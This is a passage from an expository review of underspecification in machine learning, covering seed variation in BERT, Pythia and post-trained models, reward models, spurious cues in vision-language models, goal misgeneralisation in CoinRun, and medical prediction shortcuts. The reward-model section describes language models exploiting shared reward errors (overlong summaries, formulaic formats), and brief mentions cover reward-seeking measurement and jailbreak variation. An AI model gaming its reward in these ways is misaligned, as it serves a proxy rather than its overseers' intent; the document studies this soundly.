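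The other task was pronoun resolution, in which the predictor decides which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse told the patient that he would return with the medicine", the meaning shows that "he" is the nurse. A predictor that relies on stereotypes might choose the patient for "he" and the nurse for "she". All the predictors had held-out accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

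Webster and colleagues had already found that models with similar accuracy can encode gender correlations at very different rates. In the BERT experiment, changing the seed was enough to produce such differences. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. On the pronoun task in particular, predictors fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to have similar gender correlations. A company that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it several times would therefore see only part of the variation.

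D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained networks directly on StereoSet. Each StereoSet item has a gap in a text and three ways to fill it: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. A combined score rewards a model for rejecting the nonsense and for having no preference between the other two. The five networks' scores spanned 3.35 points on a 100-point scale, more than the scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. A single run of each model is therefore not enough to show that one architecture is less prone to stereotypes than another.

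### Language inference and the HANS test

The contrast between held-out and stress-test results is clearest in language inference, the task in the MultiNLI benchmark. The 100 predictors in the BERT experiment scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out MultiNLI data. Their scores varied much more on HANS, a stress test of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to this variation.

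This replicated an earlier result by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took one pretrained BERT and fine-tuned it on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. HANS covers three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This rule wrongly infers "the doctor paid the actor" from "the doctor was paid by the actor".
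- Subsequence: assume that a sentence follows if it appears as an unbroken string of words in the other. This rule wrongly infers "the actor danced" from "the doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that a sentence follows if it is a complete grammatical part of the other. This rule wrongly infers "the artist slept" from "if the artist slept, the actor ran".

A predictor that always followed one of these rules would score 0% on the pairs where the rule is wrong, and random guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracies across the 100 runs.

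| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, constituent rule wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% |
| HANS, subsequence rule wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Sampling noise cannot explain the widest ranges. The standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points, whereas independent errors on as few as 100 sentence pairs could produce at most 5. The held-out scores hardly varied, so this also differs from the instability that Jordan found when fine-tuning the larger BERT. Pairs of predictors gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI examples, so a developer comparing their held-out predictions would have found little reason for concern.

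In all three categories where the shortcuts fail, the mean was well below chance, so most runs relied on the shortcuts to some extent. On passive sentences, every run failed. A consistent bias therefore led the predictors to use word overlap, while the seed affected how much they relied on it and for which sentence structures. Theories of gradient descent also predict that nearly every run will learn the easier feature. That prediction fits the low averages better than it fits the wide range on swapped subjects and objects.

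McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so small random differences determine which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this. Researchers grouped the 100 predictors by loss basin, a region of weight space where low-loss paths connect solutions. The groups matched the division between predictors that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed. The two kinds of predictor therefore appear to have reached separate solutions, and more training within one basin might not have turned one kind into the other.

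Whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same rule also depends on the architecture. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained six kinds of network, 100 times each, on artificial data compatible with two grammatical rules. Some kinds learned the same rule in every run, while for others, some runs strongly favored one rule and some the other.

### Pretraining newer language models

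BERT produces representations of text for other tasks, while most current language models generate text by predicting the next word. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) examined how much the seed matters in pretraining these generative models. They used five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they added nine runs to the existing one, for a total of 50. The seed controlled the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training text.

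Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Simple classifiers could extract similar linguistic information from their internal representations, and the models went through the same learning phases at about the same steps. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Only these two runs had sudden spikes in training loss, so a developer could have detected them without a stress test.

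This is evidence that pretraining is not a lottery in overall quality, but similar accuracy does not rule out underspecification. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Between seeds, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four answer options and a chance agreement of 25%, this corresponds to agreement on about 62% of questions. If two models each answered half of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, they would agree on only a third of questions, which is a κ of about 0.11. The models therefore had much in common, but equal accuracy did not mean equal answers.

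They also measured gender bias on three small benchmarks and found large variation. They attribute it to the benchmarks' poor reliability rather than to real differences in bias, but they do not test this. The same doubt applies to StereoSet, where five networks' scores on one set of items may be a poor guide to their behaviour on other items. It applies less to the pronoun results, because predictors that shared a pretraining seed had similar results after separate fine-tunings. Even so, the pronoun results show a systematic difference only for the templates used, and other wordings might rank the networks differently.

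None of the tests in *PolyPythias* separates a core feature from a spurious one as HANS does, and the largest model is tiny by current standards. Repeating a full pretraining run is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters that other researchers trained from different seeds but have not released.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers post-train a language model to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Repeating these stages costs less than repeating pretraining, and several recent papers report such repeated runs.

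The most detailed results on a single configuration come from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned language models with 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. For several weeks they interpreted small differences in accuracy as effects of their training data, and then they retrained one configuration with three seeds:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek |
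|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They calculate that, with this much variation, they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points. However, three runs give a very rough estimate of the variation. One bad run in three is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

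This is nearly the reverse of the HANS result, because the benchmark score changed with the seed while the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach did not. Every example in the reasoning data demonstrates reasoning in the target format, so the data strongly constrain the choice of language but may constrain the answers to logic problems much less. In one comparison, a new seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting its results on the other two classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this as a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown", rather than a loss of ability.

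Other recent papers that repeated training found less variation in the score. *PRIOR* (2026), which studies models that use tools to answer questions about images, repeated RL with three seeds from each of two starting points. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one RL stage three times from a shared starting point and tested the resulting models on factual questions. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search-assisted models with five seeds each.

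| Source | Repeated stage | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | 3 | 73.8% | 4.4 |
| *PRIOR*, one starting point | RL | 3 | 67.5% | 1.1 |
| *PRIOR*, other starting point | RL | 3 | 69.6% | 0.2 |
| *Feeling of Knowing* | RL | 3 | 68.0% | 1.0 |
| *SD-Search*, its own method | RL | 5 | 42.8% | 0.8 |
| *SD-Search*, comparison method | SFT | 5 | 42.9% | 0.7 |

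*SD-Search* describes SFT as generally more stable than RL, but a difference between 0.7 and 0.8 points over five seeds is weak evidence, and the Greek models are a counterexample. Averages over several benchmarks can hide variation. In *PRIOR*, runs from the less stable starting point had a standard deviation of 1.1 points overall but 3.4 on questions about scientific charts. *Feeling of Knowing* notes that its three runs share their earlier training stages, so they do not measure the variation of the full pipeline.

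These figures mainly describe how stable the score is. Fewer papers on post-training test whether models with similar scores behave differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run five times with different random samples from the same pool of documents. It concludes that the behaviour rate from a single run was a reasonable estimate for that kind of setting. However, the repetitions did not vary the optimiser's seed. By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models from the same post-training recipe differ in which adversarial prompts defeat their safeguards.

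### Reward models

Much of the RL in post-training depends on a second network, the reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model is itself a predictor, and its held-out test measures how often it gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, tested whether this pipeline is underspecified. They pretrained Google's language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of an assistant's replies, and whether a summary is faithful to its source. Within each group of 25 reward models for the same task and size,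 held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

One form of underspecification follows directly from the loss function. The standard model of preferences sets the probability that a person prefers response 2 to response 1 at

σ(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rewards of 1 and 2 therefore imply the same preference as rewards of 6 and 7, a probability of about 73%. A reward model can add any constant to all the responses to a prompt without changing its loss. This does no harm when one model ranks the responses to a single prompt, but it makes the median or minimum of several models' rewards meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero.

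The differences between reward models were more serious when the models were used to select outputs or train language models. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. With 16 responses to choose from, reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both the Reddit and helpfulness tasks and at every size. Each reward model scored its own choices somewhat higher than models with the same pretraining seed did, and much higher than models with a different pretraining seed did. Larger reward models did not close this gap.

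A simple calculation shows why selection has this effect. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will have an average reward of about 2.5 but an average true quality of only 1.25, because selection favours responses that the model overrates. A second reward model whose errors are unrelated to the first's would score the chosen response at 1.25 on average. One that shares half of the error variance would also overrate it, at about 1.9. Differences between reward models that hardly affect accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore become important when an optimiser searches for the highest reward.

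RL increases the shift because it changes the distribution of outputs that the reward model scores. As RL progressed on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked five responses to the same prompt. Agreement fell, especially when they applied only a weak penalty for moving away from the original language model. Agreement was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

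They then combined five reward models into an ensemble, for example by taking the median reward. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both beat single models. The calculation above gives the same order: choosing a response by the average of five reward models gives a true quality of about 1.6 when their errors are unrelated and about 1.4 when they share half of the error variance, compared with 1.25 for one model.

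Averaging cannot remove an error that every member of an ensemble makes, and the language models learned to exploit such errors. Summaries became too long when Eisenstein and colleagues trained for quality, and too short when they trained for factual accuracy. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Length and format are spurious features here, since a summary is not better just because it is longer.

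The shared errors may have a different cause from the disagreements. If people in the preference data tend to choose longer responses, perhaps because these usually contain more information, a reward model can lower its held-out loss by rewarding length, which would be a structural conflict. Alternatively, length may just be easier to learn than quality. Retraining cannot distinguish these two explanations. The disagreements between pretraining seeds, however, are direct evidence of underspecification.

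### Spurious cues in models that read images

Multimodal language models can answer questions about images. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) developed *SpurLens*, an automatic method for finding the spurious cues these models use. Given an object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road. For each of these cues, an object detector ranks a large set of photographs by how clearly the cue is present. The researchers then ask the model being tested whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking, and compare its answers.

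They measure two kinds of error. The model may miss an object in the photograph when the cue is absent, or hallucinate an object that isn't there when the cue is present. For each object, they report the cue with the largest effect. The table gives average results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Absent object reported, cue present | Absent object reported, cue absent |
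|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All these models are small, and only Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is recent. Its gaps were smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to compare models directly.

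Reporting only the strongest cue exaggerates the effect. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and a true accuracy of 90%, the gap for a cue with no effect has a standard error of about 4 points. The largest of ten such gaps would average about 6 points, and averaging over many objects would not remove this bias. Hosseini and colleagues found the effects significant against a random baseline, but the true recognition gaps are probably smaller than those in the table. The hallucination results are more reliable, because at a true rate of 2% the same selection would produce a gap of about 3 points, and the observed gaps were between 6.5 and 19.2.

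The photographs also differ in other ways, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden as well as lacking a road. To isolate the effect of context, Hosseini and colleagues removed the parts of each image that contained the object before the network processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it, compared with 5.5% of completely black images. These altered images are unlike anything in normal use, and the shape of the missing region could hint at the object, but the difference between 35.3% and 15.1% is hard to explain without the cue.

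Instructing the model to ignore misleading backgrounds did little to close the gaps, even when the prompt named the strongest spurious cue. Part of the problem seems to lie in the vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers for the language model. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output had an average gap of about 6 points on a set of ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model.

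*SpurLens* shows that multimodal models rely on spurious cues, but it doesn't show that their training pipelines are underspecified. The comparison didn't include retrained versions of the models, so we don't know whether a model trained with another seed would rely on the same cues. Five models from different developers all rely on spurious cues, which suggests a common cause, such as the way objects appear together in photographs. But the strongest cue for each object could still differ between training runs.

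### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for acting in an environment rather than from labelled examples, but a feature can still be confounded with what the designer wants. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that kept their skills in a changed environment but used them to pursue an unintended goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly.

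Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin on the far right. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The game generates levels automatically, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

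In these levels, an agent gets the same reward whether it learns to reach the coin or to go right. This is version (a) of the cow example, with the coin as the core feature and the right-hand end of the level as the spurious one. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and travelled to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

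The agent is a network that maps screen images to actions, so the word "goal" needs a definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour, one in which its policy optimises some reward function and one in which its policy has no such structure. They say goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its actions are more probable under the first explanation. They could calculate these probabilities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on further tests, which supported "move right" as the goal over alternatives such as "move to the wall".

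Other games broke the link between reward and goal in different ways:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- In a maze where the target was a yellow line, the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
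- In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agent went on collecting keys it did not need before opening the remaining chests.

In the last case, collecting keys was useful in training because keys were scarce, and the agent kept collecting them after this stopped being useful. Unlike the first two cases, this one involves no single feature that always coincides with the reward.

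Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, and they suggest that going right was easier to learn, which would fit simplicity bias. Given this consistency, CoinRun is good evidence that the training reward leaves the goal open, but not that the seed decides the goal, so the pipeline is not underspecified in the narrow sense. One piece of evidence against this conclusion is that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, although both trained on the same levels.

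Later work confirmed the main result. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent with a baseline that only moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent did just 3.63% better, possibly because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one example, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original experiment and also found that agents usually ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

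Both groups that varied the training levels found that a little variety helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents reached it far more often in the test levels. A policy of always going right would still earn at least 98% of the maximum reward on these training levels, so it would remain in the near-optimal set under a tolerance of two percentage points. The agents nevertheless moved away from that policy during training, perhaps because they had a steady supply of new examples, as in the XOR model. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them in the rest of the level too.

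The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

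## What happens when medical models are retrained or moved?

The distribution of a medical model's inputs shifts whenever a clinic buys a new camera, a laboratory changes its routine or a second hospital adopts the model. Medical researchers therefore distinguish between internal validation, which is a standard held-out test on data from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation, which uses data from elsewhere. D'Amour and Heller note that external validation has historically been part of STARD and TRIPOD, two sets of reporting guidelines for medical studies, and that regulated devices must also go through steps such as risk management and clinical validation.

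Four experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* concern medicine. All four used research pipelines, so none of the results describes a product that doctors were using. D'Amour and Heller call the retinal and skin pipelines precursors for medical applications and say the experiments validated them only on randomly held-out data. A device maker would have to do more validation than that before approval.

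### Retinal photographs and skin conditions

Diabetes can damage the retina, and a photograph of the back of the eye often shows the damage before the patient notices it. The retinal pipeline fine-tunes an image network to detect this disease, called diabetic retinopathy, and a related swelling that calls for referral to a specialist. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in the random seed, then compared their performance on photographs from different types of camera, including one type that was not in the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

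The ten AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, so noise would account for some extra variation. A statistical test that allowed for this gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce variation this wide in about 7 cases out of 1,000. This is fairly strong evidence that the seed matters more on the unfamiliar camera. The experiment included only one such camera, so it provides little evidence about how much the seed would matter on another.

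The models also differed in calibration on the new camera, although their calibration was nearly the same on familiar ones. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. But a clinic that refers everyone above a fixed risk would send different numbers of patients to a specialist depending on which model it had received. With 287 photographs, the calibration curves are imprecise. If ten risk bands held about 29 photographs each, the estimated rate in a band with a true rate of 30% would have a standard error of more than eight percentage points. The comparison between two models is more precise than either curve, since both models scored the same photographs.

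The skin pipeline identifies common conditions from photographs. D'Amour and colleagues again trained ten models with different seeds, and compared their accuracy across skin types on a standard scale from I (the lightest) to VI. Overall accuracy was stable, and the variation between models appeared to exceed sampling noise only for type IV (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues rightly treat this result as exploratory, because testing even four skin types separately would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance. The skin types are also uncertain, because trained laypeople estimated them from the photographs.

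D'Amour and Heller later compared the results for the skin-type groups with those for the new camera and wrote that the seed had "induced similar variation". The skin data do not support a claim that strong, because they are compatible with a real effect in one group and also with no effect in any group. Deciding between these possibilities would take a larger test set.

### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

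The kidney study examines more specifically which signals a model uses. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common among hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The pipeline trains a recurrent network that reads a patient's electronic record in time order and predicts whether an injury will occur within the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

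In a record of this kind, the creatinine value is physiological, but the time of the blood draw and the choice of other tests to run on the sample are largely operational, meaning that they reflect how the hospital works. Most patients have their blood taken in the morning as part of a broad routine panel. A patient who worries the staff may have extra samples taken at other hours, with fewer tests. A network could therefore learn that a short panel in the evening is a bad sign. This clue is useful in the hospitals that supplied the data but may stop working in a hospital with different ward rounds.

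D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network. They scored each model by its area under the precision–recall curve, normalised to correct for how common injuries are. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of injuries that the model detects. All 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6, where a perfect score is 100.

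They then altered the test records in two ways. The first shifted every entry in a record by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning blood test appeared at another time of day. The second also deleted the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. A predictor that relied on physiology alone should give much the same answers before and after the time shift. If the pipeline doesn't determine how models use operational signals, different models should respond differently.

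The models responded differently to the altered records. Even two networks of the same type, trained with different seeds, changed their predicted risks by different amounts, although their predictions were similar on the original records. But the effect on overall performance was modest. When D'Amour and colleagues scored the models separately for each part of the day, the spread between models was about 1.2 points on the original records and 1.6 to 2.0 points on the altered ones. Much of that spread was between types of network rather than between seeds.

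The alterations are also imperfect tests of whether a model relies on a shortcut. Kidney function follows a daily rhythm, so the time of day carries a little physiological information. Deleting blood tests removes their values as well as the fact that someone ordered them, so a model that got worse after the deletion may have lost real medical evidence.

None of this shows whether the models needed the operational signals, as they would in a structural conflict. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamp from the inputs and trained again. The score was 36.8, slightly above the range of the 15 original models. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but removing the timestamp did not visibly lower the score.

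A network that never receives the timestamp computes a function that the original network could also compute by giving the timestamp no weight. That function scores as well as the others, so it belongs to the near-optimal set of the original pipeline. The training data therefore do not force a model to use the timestamp. If some of the 15 models did use it, they did so because of something other than held-out performance, as underspecification predicts.

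This argument applies only to the timestamp, though. After the timestamp was removed, the time of day could still be predicted from the remaining data with 85% accuracy, presumably because morning panels look different from evening ones. The new model may therefore have used the same operational signal indirectly. To show that no such signal is necessary, a researcher would have to train a model on records in which the timing and choice of tests carry no information, and find that it scores just as well. This seems doubtful for the choice of tests, because a doctor who orders an extra test has often seen something at the bedside that isn't in the record, and a predictor that ignores the order loses that information. The kidney pipeline could thus be underspecified with respect to the time of day but structurally conflicted with respect to the test orders.

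### Polygenic scores in a new population

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built scores for eye pressure from genetic data in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models are linear, which makes the source of the ambiguity easy to see.

Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. If one of them affects the trait, its neighbours will be correlated with the trait too, and it is hard to tell from the data which one is the cause. Analysts usually group such variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. If a causal variant and its neighbour have a correlation of 0.98 in the training population, a score that uses the neighbour captures 0.98², or about 96%, of the variance that the causal variant explains, so the choice hardly matters on held-out data from that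 population. In a population with a different ancestry, the correlation might be 0.6, and the neighbour would then capture 36%.

D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 predictors by choosing different representatives at random. All performed comparably on held-out British participants. Performance varied much more on participants whom the study labels "non-British", and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A predictor whose representatives were chosen by a standard rule did slightly better than the random ones on the British group, but no better on the "non-British" group.

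With 1,000 predictors, the true correlation is probably above zero, but 0.135 is too weak to help anyone choose among them for the new population. As with the image classifiers, noise in the nearly equal held-out scores may explain part of the weakness, but the analyst has only those scores to use.

Unlike the other three experiments, this one varied the choice of representative variants. An ordinary pipeline chooses them by a fixed rule and would return the same ones every time. The 1,000 predictors therefore show what the near-optimal set contains, but not that retraining would produce variation. This is underspecification in the broad sense, in which how well the score transfers depends on a convention that nobody chose with the new population in mind. Of the four medical studies, this one has the clearest mechanism, because it is easy to see which features are interchangeable in one population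 and which might not be in another.

### Surgical ink

In the remaining cases, researchers took finished models or trained new ones and changed the images or the hospital, rather than retraining one pipeline with new seeds. Three of these cases are the usual examples of medical shortcuts. Each raises the question of whether an equally accurate predictor existed that didn't use the shortcut. Researchers used the timestamp experiment to try to answer the same question for kidney injury.

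Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before they photograph or remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network that recognises melanoma, using three sets of images with 130 moles and melanomas in each. According to Healio's report for clinicians, *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly identifies as harmless.

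Unlike the models in the four retraining studies, this network was approved as a medical device in the European market, as Winkler and colleagues point out. The study still took place outside routine care and does not report harm to patients. A false alarm of this kind would typically lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

There is good evidence that the network responds to ink, because changing the markings on a lesion without changing the lesion itself is close to a contrastive stress test. The evidence about why it responds is weaker. The natural explanation is that doctors mark lesions they find suspicious, so melanomas were more common among the marked lesions in the training data. Doctors also examine the whole patient, feel the lesion and ask whether it has changed. If any of this influences their decision to mark it, D'Amour and colleagues are right to treat the case as a structural conflict.

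Alternatively, the lesion alone may have been enough to reach the same held-out score, and the network may have used the ink because a patch of violet is easy to detect. Researchers could test this by cropping or painting out the ink in the training images, training again and comparing the held-out scores, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the timestamp. A lower score without the ink would point to conflict. Until someone runs that comparison on this network's training data, the structural diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The advice in Healio's headline to avoid marking the skin before taking the image works under either diagnosis.

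### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

For chest X-rays, the structural diagnosis has better evidence because Zech, Badgeley and colleagues manipulated the correlation directly in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources. They trained research networks on images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and kept those from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for external validation.

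Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images, so knowing the hospital was enough to make a good guess. In the two training hospitals, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and uses only the hospital gives these images just two possible scores, so its AUC is the average of those two shares, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

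Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The table compares the AUC of their pneumonia detectors with that of the hospital rule.

| Training data | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana (external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
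| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital rule only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on pooled test images but only 0.815 in Indiana. Within each training hospital (the first two columns), it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. It did better on the pooled images only because that test also compared patients across hospitals. This suggests that the pooled score overstated how well the network could read an X-ray anywhere, and that the Indiana score was close to its real ability rather than the result of losing skill at a new hospital. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because there were only 39 pneumonia images.

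To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one cohort both hospitals had the same rate. In others, the rates were 9% and 1%, or 9.9% and 0.1%. The hospital alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.71 when the rates are 9% and 1%, and no better than chance when they are equal. The network trained on the balanced cohort did equally well on internal and external images. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, internal performance rose, but the gain did not carry over to the Indiana images.

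Given this, an equally accurate predictor without the shortcut probably did not exist for these networks on the pooled data. They could not diagnose pneumonia with near certainty from the image, and knowing the hospital added information that the lungs did not provide. This is therefore a structural conflict, and retraining with a new seed would be unlikely to remove it. A network that could read X-rays much better might escape the conflict, as in the cow example. It would also need cleaner labels, since software had extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, with errors that may differ between the two.

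Calibration worsened more than ranking did. A calibration slope of 1 means that observed rates of disease rise in step with predicted risks. In Zech and colleagues' comparisons, the slope ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. Differences this large come mostly from the change in how common the disease is, and they would appear in every retrained copy of the model.

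### COVID-19 detectors

Within months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups had trained networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays, often with data collected hurriedly from several sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained such models on one dataset and tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on an external dataset. The models did very well on the held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the external dataset. If performance means the AUC above the chance level of 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to about 0.75 would be a loss of this size.

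Models trained on the second dataset, which came from a single region, also did well on internal images and badly on external ones. The researchers had expected such a dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but collecting data from similar hospitals evidently does not always prevent them.

Removing the known confounders is not enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to train networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays after addressing large age differences between the patient groups, traces of low-resolution source files and, by cropping each image to the lungs, differences in positioning. The networks still learned to exploit the source of the data. Possible causes, according to the study, include severely ill patients lying down for an X-ray while others stand. A hospital may also reserve one machine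 for its COVID-19 ward, so that features specific to that machine's images reveal the diagnosis.

When each class comes mostly from its own source, some combinations of disease and source are rare or missing, much as in version (a) of the cow example. Unlike the animals in that example, however, some patients are hard to classify from the core feature alone, because infected lungs can look normal and other kinds of pneumonia can look like COVID-19. The missing combinations made the source a perfect clue to the class, so using it improved accuracy where visible disease was ambiguous. On this reading, a predictor that used only visible disease could not have matched the near-perfect internal scores, and those scores were a warning that the model relied on the source.

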